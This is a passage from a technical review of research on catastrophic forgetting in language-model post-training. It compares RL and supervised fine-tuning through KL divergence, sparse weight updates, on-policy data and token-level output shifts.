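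*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar mixture: SFT on new data alone reaches its optimum when the old component has zero weight. But these mixture models have no prompts. A real language model's output depends on the prompt, so learning new answers to chemistry questions need not make its previous responses to poem requests less likely.

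### A common cause of sparsity and retention

The output-shift account can also explain why sparse updates appear to protect capabilities. If training on a model's own text keeps weight changes small, many of them disappear in rounding, and the outputs also change little. Sparse updates would then occur alongside retained capabilities even if making an update sparser in some other way did not protect those capabilities.

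Several results fit this explanation. Earlier comparisons showed that the source of the training text strongly affects how many weights change, and float32 training removed the sparsity without affecting performance. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they used the model's own answers, and two used answers from other models. In each pair, one method learned only from correct answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with less forgetting and smaller KL shifts, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

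Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. After training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and none with RL. Removing RL's KL penalty usually made little difference, and a simpler algorithm without the usual advantage estimate led to about as little forgetting in most cases.

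Unchanged representations could be a third effect of the same cause. A model computes its outputs from its activations, so a small output shift can preserve the activations only indirectly, by limiting which updates training makes. The high CKNNA score after RL may therefore have accompanied the small output shift without resulting from it.

On-policy data may not be the underlying cause, however. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small Llama models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the order of the KL divergence in the training loss, and the learning rate. Sparsity here is the share of weights that changed by less than $10^{-6}$:

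| Learning rate | Change in score on seven other benchmarks | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | At most 1.3 points | 85.3% to 89.6% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | Down 11.2 to 14.0 points | 51.9% to 60.0% |

Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text mattered far less, and teacher-written text gave updates at least as sparse in every matched comparison. With KL(teacher ‖ student), accuracy on the trained tasks was 71% to 73% at both learning rates, so the extra forgetting did not come with higher accuracy. Yu and colleagues had found much sparser updates from on-policy distillation than from SFT on fixed data, but their SFT update was also about 17 times as large.

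In these experiments, raising the learning rate both made updates denser and worsened forgetting, which is a clear case of a common cause. But they don't fully test the explanation in *RL's Razor*. In distillation, the student has to match the teacher whatever the source of the text. In RL, the model's own answers, reweighted by reward, also determine the training target. So RL may stay close to the original model because this target is nearby and the learning rate is low, not because of the sampling itself.

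*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) offers some support for the importance of a nearby target. They taught models new facts from documents, without RL. Models trained on their own rephrasings of the documents, or with an added KL penalty, lost about as much skill in mathematics, code and instruction following as models given ordinary fine-tuning. In their own method, which did much better, a frozen copy of the model reads the first part of a document and predicts the next sentence, and the trained model learns to match those predictions without seeing the first part. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this kept the loss in mathematics below 5 points, compared with more than 25 for ordinary fine-tuning. Although the model generated none of the training text, it learned to match predictions from a copy of itself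 that had seen more of the document.

### Weaker results in language models

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. If the relation is linear, forward KL explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*, though the 71% comes from a more flexible quadratic fit.

The correlation is low partly because it pools different tasks. The values Chen and colleagues list for 18 fine-tuned models reproduce the 0.52, but KL reaches 1,255 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and never exceeds 61.1 on the other tasks. Within each task, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough because there are only six models per task, but they agree much better with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings.

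Most of the agreement between KL and forgetting comes from the difference between RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues also compared SFT on another model's answers with "Self-SFT", which uses the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons, the model with the larger KL forgot less. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points with SFT, but had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points with Self-SFT.

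These results also give no single KL threshold below which a model's capabilities are safe. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after RL on Countdown and lost nothing on the other tasks. KL still seems useful for comparing very different training methods on the same task.

Self-SFT is also a problem for the simplest theoretical explanation. Its training data comes from rejection sampling on the original model, so by the lemma its target is the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Yet on MMLU, Self-SFT left the small Llama model with a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while RL gave a KL of 4.1 and a drop of 0.3 points. Training evidently overshot the target, probably because the model saw at most five sampled answers per question, each twice, and learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. This problem hardly arises in a toy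 task with ten labels. When Chen and colleagues generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting.

Another difficulty is which prompts to use when measuring output shift. Forward KL on the new task is convenient because developers have those prompts, but forgetting concerns other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that standard RL did forget. They argue that KL on the new task predicts forgetting only when the new and old tasks are similar enough. For KL on an old task, they prove that

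$$|\text{change in expected reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL per token on the old model's answers. This is a real guarantee about capabilities, but a weak one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can be 1,000 tokens long, guaranteeing a loss of at most one percentage point requires an average KL of no more than $2\times10^{-7}$ per token.

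Even KL on old tasks doesn't always correctly rank models by how much they forget. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on benchmarks of earlier skills, and their RL model shifted more than their SFT model but kept more of those skills. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits how much a model can forget but doesn't require a model that shifts more to forget more. The result is one comparison on one 3-billion-parameter model, and the uncertainty already noted about RL's starting point applies to it.

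### Output shifts in a few tokens

An average KL divergence can also hide where the outputs changed. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after RL, at each token of the RL model's answers to competition mathematics problems. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). The divergence was near zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a relatively conservative RL recipe, and at over 83% for DAPO, which allows larger changes. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

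Some of the near-zero divergences may come from how Meng and colleagues measured them. They first discarded unlikely tokens, as the models do when generating text. If both models have only the same single token left, the divergence is zero, even if that token's probability before the cutoff rose from 0.97 to 0.99. They also report checks with other cutoffs and with estimates of the full distribution.

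The few changed positions mattered a great deal. Meng and colleagues let one model write an answer but had the other choose the token wherever the two diverged strongly, up to a set number of times. These are the results on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| RL recipe | Model writing most of the answer | Tokens changed, average | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
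| SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

A small average shift in a model's output can accompany a large change in what the model can do. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a divergence of 0.3 and the rest have none. The average is 0.006, the same as if every token had a divergence of 0.006, but only the concentrated shift is likely to change the model's line of reasoning.

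Output changes concentrated in a few tokens are separate from sparse weight updates, because the model uses the same weights at every position. They also don't necessarily mean that RL created new features. Where the RL model and the original diverged, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. RL mostly changed which of several plausible tokens ranked first, and existing features could be enough for that.

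For a fixed probe, where the output shift occurs may matter more than its average size. Meng and colleagues found the largest average divergence near the beginning of the answer. The activation at the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the answer's first token, and Ravulapalli and Chadha tested their probe on that activation. A comparison averaged over whole answers could miss a change at that position. Even where the outputs stayed the same, the activations that produced them may have changed.
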